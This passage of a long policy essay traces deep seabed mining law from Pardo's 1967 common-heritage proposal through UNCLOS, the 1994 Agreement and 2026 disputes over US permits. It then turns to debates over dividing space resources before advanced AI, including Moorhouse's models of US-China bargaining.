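That would help only if they also agreed on who may mine where. The Artemis Accords are not legally binding, and China and Russia, the two governments most likely to dispute a site with the United States, have not signed them. Countries without rockets are in an even weaker position. The Outer Space Treaty bars other countries from claiming the Moon, but under the reading that most spacefaring states now favour, it gives countries without rockets no right to a share of what a mine there produces.

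## The deep seabed as common heritage, 1967 to 2026

On 1 November 1967, nine months after governments began signing the Outer Space Treaty, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed a more generous rule for the deep seabed. He wanted the seabed to be the common heritage of mankind, held for everyone by an international agency that would spend most of the income on poor countries.

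The law of the time did little to prevent a scramble for the seabed. A 1958 convention gave each coastal state the resources of the seabed off its coast to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far down as anyone could exploit them. Each improvement in drilling could move the limit outwards, and the convention, read literally, might one day let coastal states divide the whole ocean floor among themselves. Pardo also feared that the great powers would put weapons there. President Johnson had warned in July 1966 against a race to grab the lands under the high seas, which he said should remain "the legacy of all human beings".

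In December 1969 the UN General Assembly resolved that states and companies must not exploit the deep seabed until an international regime existed. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and most other countries with any prospect of mining voted against the moratorium. They did not consider themselves bound by it, because such resolutions are only recommendations.

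A year later the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It declared the seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind, ruled out claims of sovereignty, and called for a treaty to settle the remaining questions. The United States voted in favour. Rich and poor countries could both support the declaration because it left open who would run the mines and whether anyone could start before the treaty was ready.

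### The treasure that stayed on the seabed

The expected riches were manganese nodules, dark, roughly potato-sized lumps that lie on the seabed four to six kilometres down. They contain nickel, copper and cobalt as well as manganese. The British survey ship HMS *Challenger* found the first ones in 1873, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The best-known nodule field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

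Pardo took his figures from a 1965 book by the American engineer John Mero. The table compares them with a 2013 estimate for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone by the geologist James Hein and colleagues.

| Metal | Pardo's figure for the Pacific, 1967 | How long he said it would last | Estimate for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion tonnes | 400,000 years | 6.0 billion tonnes |
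| Nickel | 14.7 billion tonnes | 150,000 years | 0.27 billion tonnes |
| Copper | 7.9 billion tonnes | 6,000 years | 0.23 billion tonnes |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion tonnes | 200,000 years | 0.04 billion tonnes |

The zone is only part of the Pacific, but it is the part miners most want. It holds between 1% and 3% of what Pardo promised, yet several times as much cobalt as the known reserves on land. The forecasters' worst errors were about the cost of raising the nodules and the future price of the metals.

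Pardo expected his agency to take in about $6 billion a year by 1975, leaving $5 billion (nearly $50 billion in today's money) for development after expenses. By 2026 no one had paid a royalty on any commercial cargo. In tests, one consortium raised about 800 tonnes of nodules in 1978, and the Canadian firm now called The Metals Company raised about 3,000 tonnes in 2022.

In 1974 the CIA used a ship to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, under the cover story that the ship had been built for the businessman Howard Hughes to mine seabed nodules. The story made commercial nodule mining seem closer than it was.

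Pardo's income forecast had also assumed that the agency's territory would begin close to shore, where the oil is. While diplomats negotiated a new law of the sea between 1973 and 1982, coastal states claimed the seabed near shore for themselves as 200-mile zones and continental shelves, the same kinds of claim now in dispute around Svalbard. They must share some of what they extract beyond 200 miles, at a rate that rises to 7% of production. To Pardo's bitter disappointment, governments thus divided the seabed whose value they knew and made only the rest, a little over half of the total, common heritage.

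### How Part XI was supposed to work

Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea turned these principles into rules for the international seabed, which the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, manages on mankind's behalf. A miner with a contract from the Authority owns the minerals once it recovers them, whereas the Outer Space Treaty leaves open who would own ice extracted from the Moon.

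Negotiators struggled to agree on who would mine. Many developing countries wanted the Authority to do all the mining, while industrial countries wanted it only to register companies' claims. In 1976 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, helped broker a compromise known as the parallel system. Companies and state agencies could mine if a member state sponsored them, and the Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

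The Enterprise had no money, ships or skills, so the negotiators required member states and mining companies to help it. Member states had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. If the Enterprise could not buy equivalent mining technology on the open market, companies with contracts had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms. Developing countries that wanted to mine could invoke the same duty.

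Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land, including Zambia and Zaire but also Canada, a large nickel producer. Article 151 tied the limit to the growth in demand for nickel. If P is the first year of commercial mining and C(y) is the trend in world nickel consumption in year y, the ceiling in year t is

[C(P − 1) − C(P − 6)] + 0.6 × [C(t) − C(P − 1)]

Seabed miners could therefore supply all the growth in demand from the five years before mining began, and 60% of the growth after that. Suppose the world used 700,000 tonnes of nickel six years before mining began, and demand grew by 3% a year. Consumption would reach about 811,000 tonnes in the year before mining began and 941,000 tonnes in the fifth year of mining. The ceiling that fifth year would be 111,000 + 0.6 × 129,000, or about 189,000 tonnes. The Authority had to reserve 38,000 tonnes of this for the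 Enterprise, roughly the output of one large mine, which would leave room for about four more mines of that size.

The convention also had an unusually strong review clause. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would re-examine the whole system. If the conference could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments. These would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them, so a government that joined could not know which rules it would later have to follow.

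### One applicant, two sites

The Enterprise needed a site to mine, but only the companies had surveyed the seabed. The negotiators adapted the rule for sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Under Annex III of the convention, an applicant must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of "equal estimated commercial value", and hand over all its data on both. The Authority then picks one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant gets the other.

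The rule works well when both sides can judge the sites. If an applicant divides an area worth 200 into parts worth 140 and 60, the Authority will take the better part and leave the applicant with 60. An even division guarantees the applicant 100, so it has an incentive to divide fairly and the Authority does not need to trust it.

The difficulty is that nearly everything the Authority knows about the sites comes from the applicant. Let the better part be worth H and the worse part L, and let q be the chance that the Authority reserves the better part. Compared with an even division of the same area, an uneven one brings the applicant an average gain of

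(½ − q) × (H − L)

This is positive only if q is less than a half, so the applicant gains on average from cheating only when the Authority chooses worse than it would by tossing a coin. If the Authority knows nothing, the applicant will sometimes keep the 140 and sometimes the 60, still averaging 100. But an applicant that surveys selectively, or leaves out its best samples, can make the poor part look rich. If that cuts q to 0.2, the applicant can expect 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 60, or 124.

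Misleading data are therefore worse for the Authority than none. If it suspects that the company has misled it, it can protect its average share by ignoring the data and choosing at random. An independent survey would be better but expensive. Neither remedy helps if the company keeps its best site out of the application and saves it for an affiliate.

Even if the two parts hold equal minerals, they may also differ in how easily their holders can use them. A mining company can exploit its half, but the Enterprise still has no ship, and most developing countries cannot pay for one. Some have instead let foreign companies into the reserved areas. In 2011 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, obtained about 75,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML) obtained a similar amount soon afterwards. Both now belong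 to The Metals Company. In 2016 the Cook Islands took an area that a Belgian company had given up under the rule, with the same company as its partner, so the company that had divided the site ended up with an interest in both parts.

Sponsorship brings these countries fees, training and possible payments from mining, so they may reasonably prefer it to leaving the reserved sites unused. But running the mine would benefit them much more. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the Authority had given the company's executives data that helped them identify valuable reserved sites. The Authority denied breaking its rules. If the report is right, data meant to help the Authority choose good sites for poor countries also helped a foreign company decide which of those sites it wanted.

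For some minerals, the Authority no longer requires applicants to provide a second site. They may instead offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture. This applies to metal-rich sulphides around hot springs and crusts on undersea mountains, which occur in patches, so nobody can tell whether two sites are equal without costly exploration.

### Why the United States refused

The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. Britain and West Germany abstained and did not sign. France and Japan signed but held back from ratifying.

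President Ronald Reagan accepted most of the convention, including its rules on navigation and coastal zones, but rejected Part XI. He objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology, the Authority's voting rules and the possibility that its income would go to national liberation movements. He also objected that the review conference could impose amendments on the United States without the Senate's consent. Part of what he rejected was an American proposal, since Kissinger had offered help with finance and technology six years earlier.

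The objection to the review conference was the strongest, because no later policy or favourable market could have resolved it. The production ceiling mattered less than either side supposed, because nobody has yet opened a mine. Both sides greatly overestimated the seabed's value, which led developing countries to ask for more and made the United States less willing to give it. Uncertainty about that value did not make the bargaining fairer, contrary to what RAND's argument about the veil of ignorance would suggest, because everyone already knew which countries had the technology.

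The United States had prepared an alternative, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of June 1980, which lets the government license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress treated mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed. It meant the law to be temporary. The law barred commercial mining before 1988 and placed a small tax on the minerals, with the revenue to go into a fund for sharing under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990 without raising anything.

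West Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union passed similar laws. In August 1984 eight Western-aligned governments agreed not to license sites that overlapped one another's. The American regulator, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued exploration licences to four consortia that year.

This arrangement was in effect a small division of the seabed among the states able to mine it. It protected a company from rivals in the other seven countries but not from those elsewhere, and more than a hundred governments considered it illegal. No consortium went on to mine. Legal doubt may have discouraged lenders, but weak metal prices in the 1980s would probably have stopped the projects anyway.

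### What the 1994 Agreement removed

By 1990 neither side was getting what it wanted. The convention was approaching the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, but nearly all had come from developing countries, which would have had to pay for an Authority with no mines to supervise. The industrial countries wanted the rest of the convention to take effect, and the end of the Cold War had weakened support for state-run enterprises. Lower metal prices had given both sides less reason to fight over the seabed. The UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks in July 1990.

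The General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Diplomats called it an "implementation" agreement, which let them avoid the convention's slow amendment procedure, but it cancelled much of Part XI.

| Subject | 1982 convention | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if it could not buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise must buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures |
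| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Member states had to finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Voting | The Council, a 36-member executive body, could outvote the main consumers and investors on many questions | A majority within any of four groups of Council members can block a decision |
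| Review | Three-quarters of the members could eventually change the system for all | No compulsory review conference |

Two of the four groups have only four members each, one made up of major consumers of the metals and the other of major investors in seabed mining. Three industrial states in either group can therefore block a decision if the Council fails to reach consensus. The agreement also guaranteed a seat to the country with the largest economy, which meant the United States.

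Non-appropriation, the Authority's control of mining, the sharing of benefits and the reserved areas survived, but the negotiators weakened the reserved-area rule too. If the Enterprise does not apply to use a reserved site within fifteen years, the company that gave up the site may apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a joint venture. The fifteen years start when the site is reserved or when the Enterprise becomes independent of the Authority's secretariat, whichever is later. The Enterprise is still not independent, so the reserve remains in place for now.

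### Revision or surrender

Developing countries kept the common heritage principle but gave up nearly everything else they had won in 1982. They had the votes, and the convention was about to take effect on their terms, but the industrial countries had the money and the ships and could stay out. On this view the agreement was a surrender, and later events support that reading. The Enterprise has never mined, and in 2026 its interim head was still only studying how it might operate.

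The argument for calling the 1994 agreement a revision is that developing countries gave up rights they could not have used. Companies that refused to apply for contracts would not have had to share their technology, and governments that refused to join would not have had to provide loans. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia joined within about three years of the agreement. The Authority now has more than 170 members, whose companies have to apply to it for contracts instead of to one another's governments. The negotiators also agreed to use part of the Authority's income to help developing countries whose mines on land lose business.

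The developing countries gave up rights they could not have used and kept a veto and a claim to a share. This was a reasonable trade as long as the industrial countries kept their side of it. The United States, for which negotiators had made the largest changes, did not. It signed the 1994 Agreement, and President Bill Clinton sent the agreement to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on either. In July 2026 the Authority's members were still keeping a place for the United States. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Italy won a Council seat on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

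The rules were easiest to revise when the seabed seemed worthless. Demand for battery metals has since revived interest in the nodules, and the Authority's members have found it much harder to agree.

### Nauru's two-year deadline

The Authority signed its first exploration contracts in 2001. By July 2026 it had issued 31 of them to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). These contracts let holders survey and test but not mine commercially. Before it can allow commercial mining, the Authority needs a set of rules, the Mining Code, covering royalties, inspections and environmental damage.

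In 1994 the industrial countries foresaw that opponents of mining might delay the rules indefinitely, so they obtained a safeguard that the Moon Agreement lacks. If a member state announces that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Council must complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and receives an application, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever rules exist.

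In the summer of 2021 Nauru, a state with about 12,000 inhabitants, invoked this clause on behalf of NORI, a subsidiary of a Canadian firm. Rich countries had designed the clause as a safeguard for their own companies. The two-year period ended on 9 July 2023 without a Mining Code. Later that month the Council said that mining should not begin without rules and set itself a new target of 2025, which it also missed.

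Lawyers disagree about whether the Council would have had to approve an application. Nauru's supporters read the clause as requiring approval, at least provisionally. Others answer that the Council's duty to "consider" an application includes the power to reject it, especially since the convention also requires the Authority to protect the marine environment. Nobody has tested either reading, because NORI did not apply. The deadline increased pressure on the negotiators but did not produce agreement.

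A growing number of governments oppose mining for now. Palau, Fiji and Samoa began a campaign for a moratorium in 2022. By the end of the Authority's July 2026 session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a pause, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. In 1969 poor countries wanted a moratorium to stop rich ones from taking the nodules before everyone had agreed how to share them. Today's supporters, who include Britain, France and Brazil, worry mainly about life on the seabed. The nodules take millions of years to form, and some animals live on them. In 2025 scientists who returned to the site of a 1979 mining test found its tracks still visible, although some animals had come back.

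This disagreement also divides the countries that the common heritage principle was meant to help. Nauru and Tonga sponsor mining companies and want the rules finished, while Palau and Fiji, which fish in the same ocean, want a moratorium on mining.

Revenue would be a poor reason to hurry seabed mining. If one mine raised 3 million tonnes of nodules a year, with $500 of metal in each tonne, a 6% royalty would bring the Authority $90 million a year. That is about half a million dollars for each member, before the Authority pays its own costs or compensates mines on land. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates in July 2026 had begun to expect that benefits would be hard to share if mining earned the Authority "little money".

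The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) describes the Mining Code as unfinished, with negotiations continuing into 2027. Contractors have spent less on exploration than they promised and blame the missing rules, while The Metals Company looked for another regulator.

### The American route

In March 2025 the company announced that it would apply to mine under the American law of 1980. On 24 April President Donald Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for seabed mining, including on the international seabed. The company's American subsidiary applied within days.

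Approval under the 1980 law takes several steps, and news reports have often confused them.

1. NOAA decides whether the application contains all the required information ("full compliance").
2. It decides whether the applicant is eligible ("certification").
3. It studies the environmental effects and invites public comment.
4. It decides whether to issue a licence to explore or a permit to mine.

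Companies previously had to explore under a licence before they could apply for a permit, but a rule that took effect on 21 January 2026 lets them apply for both together (NOAA, 2026). The Metals Company then filed a combined application for its main site in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a notice of 19 August, confirmed that the application was fully compliant and set a public hearing for 13 October. It added that the company's statements did not necessarily reflect the views of the US government.

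A separate application, for exploration only, is further along. NOAA certified it on 26 May 2026 but, as of September, had not decided whether to issue the licence (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026). The site covers about 122,000 square kilometres and holds an estimated 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules (Ocean Mining Intel, *NOAA Certifies TMC USA’s USA B Exploration License Application*). Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA withheld studies and other material that the law required it to make public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

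Hupp (2026), in *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*, reports from The Metals Company's conference call that the pending decision on its US seabed mining application concerns certification, after which the final environmental review would begin. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that the company could have its permit by mid-December. Other companies are following. Deep Sea Minerals (2026) of Vancouver announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant.

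The leases that the Trump administration awarded in November 2026 cover seabed in American federal waters, where the United States needs nobody's permission. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Investors are cautious about the international seabed too. On 12 November, The Metals Company had a market value of about $1 billion, less than a dollar per tonne of nodules in the area NOAA had certified.

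### Whether an outsider may mine

The American legal case starts from Max Huber's rule in the Palmas case that a treaty does not bind states that are not party to it. If mining the deep seabed was a freedom of the high seas before 1982, the convention's members could give it up for themselves but not for the United States. Congress has also been careful to claim only the minerals, not territory.

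Opponents reply that the common heritage principle has become customary law and so binds the United States anyway. They point out that the United States voted for the declaration of 1970 and that nearly every other state has since accepted Part XI. The United States also signed the 1994 Agreement, and a state that has signed a treaty is not supposed to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. The answer to both arguments is that the United States has consistently said that it supports sharing in principle but may mine until it accepts a treaty, and a state that objects to a custom from the start is usually not bound by it. The American position on the right to mine is stronger than the Authority's members admit, but it does not settle whether other governments must respect a company's title to what it mines.

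*The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that a state outside the convention still has customary duties to prevent environmental harm and assess it in advance, even if it owes nobody a share of the profits. Mining machines stir up clouds of sediment, which may drift out of the licensed area. The Metals Company says modelling shows that most of the sediment settles within 10 metres of the machine's tracks. If so, neighbours would have less cause for complaint, but the machine would still harm the animals in its path.

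The American applications also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed set aside for poor countries and reserved for the Enterprise, according to delegates at the July 2026 session. The Enterprise's interim head, Eden Charles, said that if members lost the reserved areas, Pardo would be turning in his grave. Greenpeace argued at the same session that NORI and TOML had gathered data under their contracts with the Authority and that their American sister company had used the data in its application. If so, the Authority's exclusive contracts helped the company prepare to leave the Authority's system.

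The Authority has responded slowly. In January 2026 its secretary-general asked all 21 contractors whether anything had happened that might put them in breach of their contracts. All said no, and two called the question unlawful. NORI and TOML then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the special court in Hamburg for such cases. These were the first contentious cases the court had heard, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that NORI wanted the court to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract.

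On 18 July the court ordered the Authority to give the two companies information about the inquiry into their conduct and told both sides not to make the dispute worse. It has not yet ruled on the main claims. On 20 July the Council took up the extension of NORI's contract, which it approved. France, Germany and several other members insisted that the extension was without prejudice to the inquiry. The Council had little basis for refusing before the inquiry finished, but the company now has both a contract from the Authority and applications pending with the Authority's rival.

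In July, all of the Authority's members reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining on the international seabed. They could not agree to ask the court for an opinion on the consequences of ignoring this rule, and will return to the question at their next session, in 2027. American officials told them that the United States had so far announced only that it had received applications.

The members have one means of pressure that does not depend on the United States. Under Article 137, they must not recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside the convention. The Metals Company may need to process its nodules in a member state, because its planned refinery in Texas might not be ready in time. Hupp reports that the company is considering a plant in Japan, whose government plans to pay up to half the cost of adapting it. If the company brings nodules mined under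 an American permit to Japan, which joined the convention in 1996, Japan will have to decide whether to recognise the company as their owner.

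## The debate over dividing the future before or after advanced AI, 2019 to 2026

Diplomats negotiated over the deep seabed decades before anyone could mine it, and they badly overestimated what it would earn. Writers on advanced AI are debating whether to divide the resources of the solar system and other stars before anyone can reach them, which is a larger version of the same problem. So far, most of this debate has been among a small group of philosophers and AI researchers.

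### The long reflection

By 2019 several philosophers at Oxford were discussing the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it wants before doing anything it cannot undo. Toby Ord gave the best-known account in *The Precipice* (2020). He proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then debate what kind of future is best, perhaps for centuries, before committing to one.

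The main reason to wait before dividing the future is that some of today's moral views are probably wrong in ways that hardly anyone has noticed. Most educated Europeans in 1494 accepted slavery, and if they could have permanently decided how a galaxy would be used, they might have made slavery part of the plan. Waiting would also sacrifice few resources. The expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a thousand years of debate would lose about one part in five million.

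This calculation assumes that everyone waits. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a very powerful world government could enforce such a pause. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped develop the idea, described a related difficulty, the lock-in paradox, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). To stop one set of values from taking over, humanity would first have to lock in some rules and institutions. Reflection might also fail to produce agreement. Supporters of rival values would then have to divide the resources anyway, and by then each group would know how strong it was.

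### Temporary rules for space

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes ways to keep options open without stopping all change. One is to delay large-scale mining and settlement in space. Governments could ban the use of certain kinds or amounts of space resources, or require international approval before anyone takes them. They could do this by treaty, or a leading country such as the United States could set a precedent alone.

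Some limits might apply only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the Earth's. A government may more readily accept a rule for a future it considers unlikely than one that binds it today. But the trigger has to be clear, unlike the Moon Agreement's test of feasibility.

A percentage is easier to check than the start of an intelligence explosion, but this one could mislead because the space economy could pass 1% of world output before anyone mines an asteroid. By the usual estimates, it was already worth about $600 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.5% of world output, mostly from satellite services and equipment.

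MacAskill also suggests adding clauses to laws and treaties that governments are writing anyway. A new space law could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance.

His broadest proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless legislators renew them, for example after 20 years. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Because an intelligence explosion could compress centuries of change into a few years, a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work. Such a reauthorisation clause is stronger than a review clause, under which the old rules continue if nobody acts.

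Expiry dates end good rules as well as bad ones. If a limit on taking space resources lapsed, as the rule that spread out the Antarctic krill catch did, whoever was most ready to take those resources would benefit most.

### The temporary agreements behind Intelsat

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after Congress approved the project. The agreements required new negotiations later.

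The signatories based votes on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could reduce that share, but never below 50.5%. On important decisions, the Americans needed another 12.5% of the votes, which required support from at least some Europeans. For launches, budgets and some other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them.

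Negotiations for permanent agreements began in 1969, the year the network reached global coverage, and the agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended the American company COMSAT's control over the network's management.

The United States accepted this because it cared most about speed and the early technical decisions. AT&T had planned a network of lower-orbit satellites, which would have served mainly rich countries. American officials wanted geostationary satellites, whose cheaper ground stations would also suit poor countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. After getting the satellites it wanted, the United States had less need for a majority. The Europeans accepted a weak position at first because everyone expected the American lead to shrink.

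That expectation may not hold for AI. If the leader expects to pull further ahead, it has little reason to promise its partners a larger say later, and they have little reason to wait for one. Forethought acknowledges that growing American dominance would make such a bargain harder. Intelsat's founders were also allies building a telephone and television network, so their success is weaker evidence about what rivals would do with far more at stake.

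### Deals that depend on uncertainty

In March 2026, Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argued that advocates of waiting overlook agreements that are possible only while the parties do not know who will win. He compared such agreements to house insurance. An owner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes, but nobody will insure a house that is already on fire.

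Moorhouse's main example is a hypothetical deal between the United States and China. Both governments believe that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Each controls 10 units of resources now. The winner will control 10,000, and the loser will drop to 1. Each side has an even chance of winning and must choose between racing and agreeing to take 5,000 units for certain.

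Whether a government should prefer an even split to a race depends on how much it values additional resources. Moorhouse assumes that each tenfold increase is worth the same, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. He measures the value of r units as log₁₀(r), which is 0 for 1 unit and 4 for 10,000. A race with an even chance of either outcome has an average value of 2, the same as the value of 100 units. Each government should therefore be indifferent between racing and receiving 100 units for certain, and should prefer the even split, which gives it 5,000.

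MacAskill similarly argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. On Moorhouse's assumptions, an 80% chance of 10,000 units is worth as much as a guaranteed 1,585 units, while an 80% share is a guaranteed 8,000.

An even split can remain acceptable when the odds are uneven. Let p be the American chance of winning.

1. For the United States, racing has an average value of p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0, or 4p.
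2. A certain 5,000 units has a value of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.70.
3. The United States prefers the split if 4p is less than 3.70, which means that p is below about 0.925.
4. China's chance is 1 − p, so it prefers the split if 4(1 − p) is less than 3.70, which means that p is above about 0.075.

Both therefore prefer an even split to a race as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, Moorhouse finds that some division would still suit both, but the favourite would demand more than half. The least each side would accept is 10^(4p), where p is its chance of winning. The surplus from a deal is whatever remains after both receive their minimum.

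| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The table also shows why delay reduces the surplus. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will either raise the American chance to 90% or lower it to 10%. Either way, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. Whatever the starting odds, news that moves them toward even adds less to the surplus, on average, than news that moves them away from even subtracts.

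The weaker side usually has more reason to settle early. The leader may prefer to wait, because its position improves if it pulls further ahead. Moorhouse replies that the weaker side can offer the leader a larger share now, drawn from the surplus that waiting would destroy.

The wide range from 8% to 92% comes mostly from the assumption that governments value resources logarithmically. If they valued resources by their square root, which still makes each extra unit worth less than the last, both would accept an even split only between about 30% and 70%. If they valued every unit equally, they would gain nothing by replacing a fair gamble with its average payoff.

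A government may care little about a second galaxy once it has one, but a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the second as highly as the first. The argument from risk therefore gives two such utilitarians no reason to divide the universe early.

They could instead profit by insuring people who dislike risk. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will either both own 100 units or both own 10, with equal probability. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob fears ending up with little. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if they get 100 each, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they get 10 each. The deal raises Annie's average holding from 55 units to 66. It also raises the value Bob places on his prospects from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5.

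### The gap between the United States and China

Evidence from late 2026 on AI models suggests a fairly close race. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that was the best whose weights (the numbers that define it) anyone can download. On 3 December it was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, meaning one of them had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when its developer released the weights on 4 November.

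Other measures of the American lead vary. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on one index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, the analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Public releases may understate the lead, because laboratories can have stronger unreleased models.

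The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expected it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Comparing single sites exaggerates the national difference. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one and argues that the advantage will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers.

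Nobody knows how to convert these figures into odds of a decisive strategic advantage. If each country's chance were proportional to its computing power, a seven-to-one lead would give the United States an 88% chance, and a nine-to-one lead would give it 90%. Both chances fall just inside Moorhouse's limit for an even split. But a lead in computing power may compound. If the odds followed the square of the ratio, a nine-to-one lead would give the United States odds of 81 to one, and it would want about 8,900 of the 10,000 units.

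Even odds therefore poorly describe the race in late 2026, unless the closeness of the AI models matters much more than the chips behind them. There is still a case for some deal, since Moorhouse's model allows one at any odds short of certainty. Whether equal shares would be acceptable depends on how the United States values resources. With a 90% chance of winning, it would accept an even split if it valued them logarithmically, but would hold out for about 8,100 units under the square-root measure.

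The two governments may also disagree about the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both.

### Deals over moral questions

People could also make deals that depend on which moral view turns out to be right. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Ava and Ben both assign a 10% chance to totalism, the view that a future is better the more total wellbeing it contains. Ava thinks each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good if totalism is correct, while Ben values resources equally either way. Each will own 50 units whichever view is right.

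Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if totalism proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. On average, Ben's holding rises from 50 units to 50.4. The good that Ava expects to do, by her own measure, nearly doubles, from 545 to 1,040. In a large market she could bet all her units on totalism, but at fair odds a one-in-ten bet returns only ten times the stake. Her expected gain is therefore limited to about tenfold, however important she thinks totalism would be.

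Moorhouse suggests that Ava and Ben let a future AI model decide which view is correct. They would choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the wording of the question and when to ask it, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The model could rule for either of them or cancel the deal.

Such a deal combines early commitment with deferral, since Ava and Ben fix the terms now but wait for the answer. Agreeing on the model could be almost as hard as agreeing on ethics, because training can influence which arguments a model rates as persuasive. The arithmetic also leaves out a risk to Ben. If totalism proves correct and he becomes convinced of it, he will want resources to act on it just when he has to hand them all over.

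### Commitments that people may regret

Moorhouse's main worry about early deals is that people will make permanent commitments before they are wise enough. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state property. Many people, short of money and unfamiliar with share ownership, sold theirs quickly for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People who are offered cash today for a share of distant stars could make the same mistake. If AI later did most of the work, they might never be able to earn the wealth back.

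Moorhouse proposes several guardrails:

- People would have to pass a test showing that they understood a deal before they could enter it.
- A court or an agreed future AI model could void a deal that was clearly misconceived when the parties made it.
- Nobody could commit more than a fixed fraction of their future resources, such as 10%.
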